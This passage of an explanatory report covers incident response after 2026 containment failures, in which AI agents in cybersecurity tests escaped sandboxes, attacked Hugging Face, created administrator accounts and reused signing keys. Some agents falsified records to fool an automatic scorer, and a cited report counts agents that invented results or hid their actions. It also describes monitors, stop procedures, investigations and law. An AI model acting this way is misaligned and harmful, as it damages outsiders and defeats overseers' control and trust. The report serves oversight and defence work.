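Anthropic's live monitor avoids the delay. If an agent aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But a false alarm ends a legitimate run, which could make a model look less capable than it is. The monitor also does nothing about earlier actions it missed, so staff still need a way to stop everything by hand.

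A stop has to cover future runs as well as current ones. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked anyone from launching ExploitGym and cut off outbound network access from its research sandboxes. The version that staff missed until 29 July was handling little traffic, which made it easy to overlook.

### Credentials, machines and evidence

Stopping an agent does not remove what it left behind. The administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 on 19 July existed until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the tests. Until then, anyone who had its login could have used it. That night, responders also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

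If an intruder has copied the key that a service uses to sign its logins, responders have to replace that key and every other secret the intruder could have read. Deleting accounts is not enough, because the intruder can use the key to make new logins, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July.

OpenAI reinstalled the computers it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. This time it removed the package service from that research environment instead of rebuilding it. It decided separately which kinds of work could restart, and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

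Responders have to start preserving evidence before any of this cleaning. Agents had stored files in an account on another company's platform, and OpenAI kept copies of the files when it removed them. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in those copies, which led them to connect the two incidents. Without the copies, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that its own agents were the intruders.

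Evidence can also be stored so securely that investigators can't use it, as with the encrypted model that neither OpenAI's researchers nor METR's could rerun. A developer could instead keep one copy of the model on a sealed system for investigators, though that system would need stronger containment than the one that failed.

### Whom to tell

OpenAI was slow to find out that its agents might be responsible, but it told Hugging Face the same day it suspected them. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which also reports that agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms.

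The makers of vulnerable software need a warning too, because their other customers are exposed to the same flaws. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw behind the June takeover to JFrog, which makes the package service's software. OpenAI later reported the other flaws and helped check the repairs. Anthropic wrote in September that it had notified everyone affected by its own incidents.

Public disclosure can help other developers find their own problems. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic then urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. METR (2026) also searched its own tests and, after an initial scan, had found no evidence that agents had attacked outsiders.

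### Terms for outside testers

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until it had drawn up new terms for the testing. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to commit to the terms, which do not apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards. Besides the checks on the sandbox and the tasks, testers must monitor each run continuously. The monitor must be given the limits of the exercise and must track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run exceeds those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

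The published terms set no deadline for reporting a containment failure to Anthropic, do not require testers to keep records, and do not specify who will verify that testers comply. Private contracts may cover these points, but the incidents in Irregular's environment give Anthropic good reason to check testers' sandboxes itself.

### From a cause to a new test

An investigation helps the next test only if somebody uses the findings to update the failure analysis. Each confirmed cause should lead to a new or revised failure mode, a score that reflects what happened, and a test of the remedy. The table below continues the earlier worked FMEA. The causes are real, but the scores are again invented, and the tests are suggestions.

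| Confirmed cause | Failure mode | Change in scores (severity, occurrence, detection) | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders took over five hours to begin stopping a test | Monitoring raises an alert but nobody stops the run | From 8, 5, 6 to 8, 7, 6, so the RPN rises from 240 to 336 | Raise an unannounced alert and time how long it takes to stop the last run |
| Agents regained access with old key material | A reset leaves usable keys behind | New: 9, 5, 7, an RPN of 315 | Try the old keys after every reset |
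| Anthropic's first search left out some runs that had internet access | The network is left open | From 9, 3, 8 to 9, 3, 9, so the RPN rises from 216 to 243 | Hide a known online run among the records and see whether the search finds it |
| A version of OpenAI's model stayed in use after the reported shutdown | A stop order misses a copy | New: 8, 4, 6, an RPN of 192 | Start a harmless copy under another name and see whether the order reaches it |

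The ignored alert moves from third place to first because OpenAI's responders left a dangerous test running on 27 June and were slow to stop another on 19 July. Before these incidents, a team might have thought trained staff were unlikely to leave such a test running.

Causes in a model's training are harder to confirm. Anthropic looked for the origin of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It still added tests for the behaviour, which is sensible because a test can show whether the behaviour persists even if nobody knows its cause. A team in this position should wait for the results of the new tests before lowering an occurrence score, even if it has already changed the training.

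Developers also should not explain an incident as bad luck. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages from other agents. But all three were common at OpenAI by July, so the combination is not very surprising, and an analyst who accepted that it was "rare" would score its likelihood too low.

OpenAI plans to decide in advance how to respond when a model misbehaves during training. The most serious behaviour will require immediate containment, less serious behaviour a correction during the training run, and the rest a correction before the next run. That should make it harder for a team under pressure to argue that a particular case can wait.

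### Outside investigations

A company that investigates itself chooses what to examine and what to publish. METR has conducted or agreed to several outside reviews, on very different terms.

| Review | Access | Time | Scope | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and conversations with nine researchers | Six days on site | Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information |
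| METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents | Transcripts from inside and outside the incident periods, and staff who may share confidential information | Eight weeks, with an option to extend | The four incidents | Unclear |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Unclear | One section of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | From October 2026 | Risk assessments | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |

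The investigation at OpenAI was meant to last two days. METR reports that two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts selected simply because the agent had used the main message board. This let them verify that they had most of the relevant activity, which they could not have done from OpenAI's first selection alone.

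METR and Redwood Research had a lot of data, but their review was narrow. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, as well as how training had produced the behaviour. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent another attack.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed its transcripts to leave the company.

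METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but any investigator who needs an invitation will face the same pressure.

METR's agreement with Anthropic looks better in most respects. Anthropic announced it in September and intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. If the eight weeks began then, they ended in November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by 5 December. Anthropic's own follow-up has also taken time. AISI stopped its tests on 28 July. In late October, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported Anthropic's assessment of what its model had done in those tests.

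METR has begun a broader role at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and argues that evaluators need expertise and should hold no shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the six evaluators' conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

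The right to redact can matter a good deal even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the pace of research and not the incidents, states METR's main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take much of the argument on trust.

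METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which training runs had encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedies address the cause. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also remove parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a quicker inquiry to establish the basic facts first. The work at OpenAI was closer to the quick inquiry.

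The proposal rests partly on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped their sandboxes, while others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents came from several leading developers, and METR published the count two months before the Hugging Face attack, which makes it harder to regard that attack as a one-off. The count alone does not give a rate, because it leaves out the runs that went well. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written evidence on these patterns in September.

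### What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic invited their investigators and could have refused them. The law requires large developers to report some incidents, but as of December 2026 it gives outsiders few rights to investigate.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. As enacted, its narrow definition of these incidents covers catastrophic harm, and death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would probably depend on the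 deception clause. Some agents falsified records, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

The time limit also starts only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so even a strict deadline would not have required a report for seven months. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a company has filed one.

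New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* of November 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and goes further than New York's law by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* of July 2026 describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

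The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against security threats. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

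Whether those powers cover the 2026 incidents is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*) that some lawyers think the exemption covers tests like these. Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's main attacking model, a research prototype the company never intended to release, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Under the Act, providers of the most capable models are also expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, which would have little effect if dangerous tests before release were always exempt.

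By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. As of 5 December, the investigations were still only planned.

None of the four laws appears to require a particular form of containment or name a method such as FMEA or STPA. California's comes closest among the states, because a developer's framework must explain how the developer manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, lists sandboxes among the measures against a model copying out its own weights, but signing the code is voluntary.

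California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promises to run every hacking test in a sealed sandbox can therefore break the law by leaving a connection open, while a company that promises only "appropriate safeguards" can much more easily argue that it complied. Until the law sets a minimum standard, developers have a reason to make vague promises about containment.
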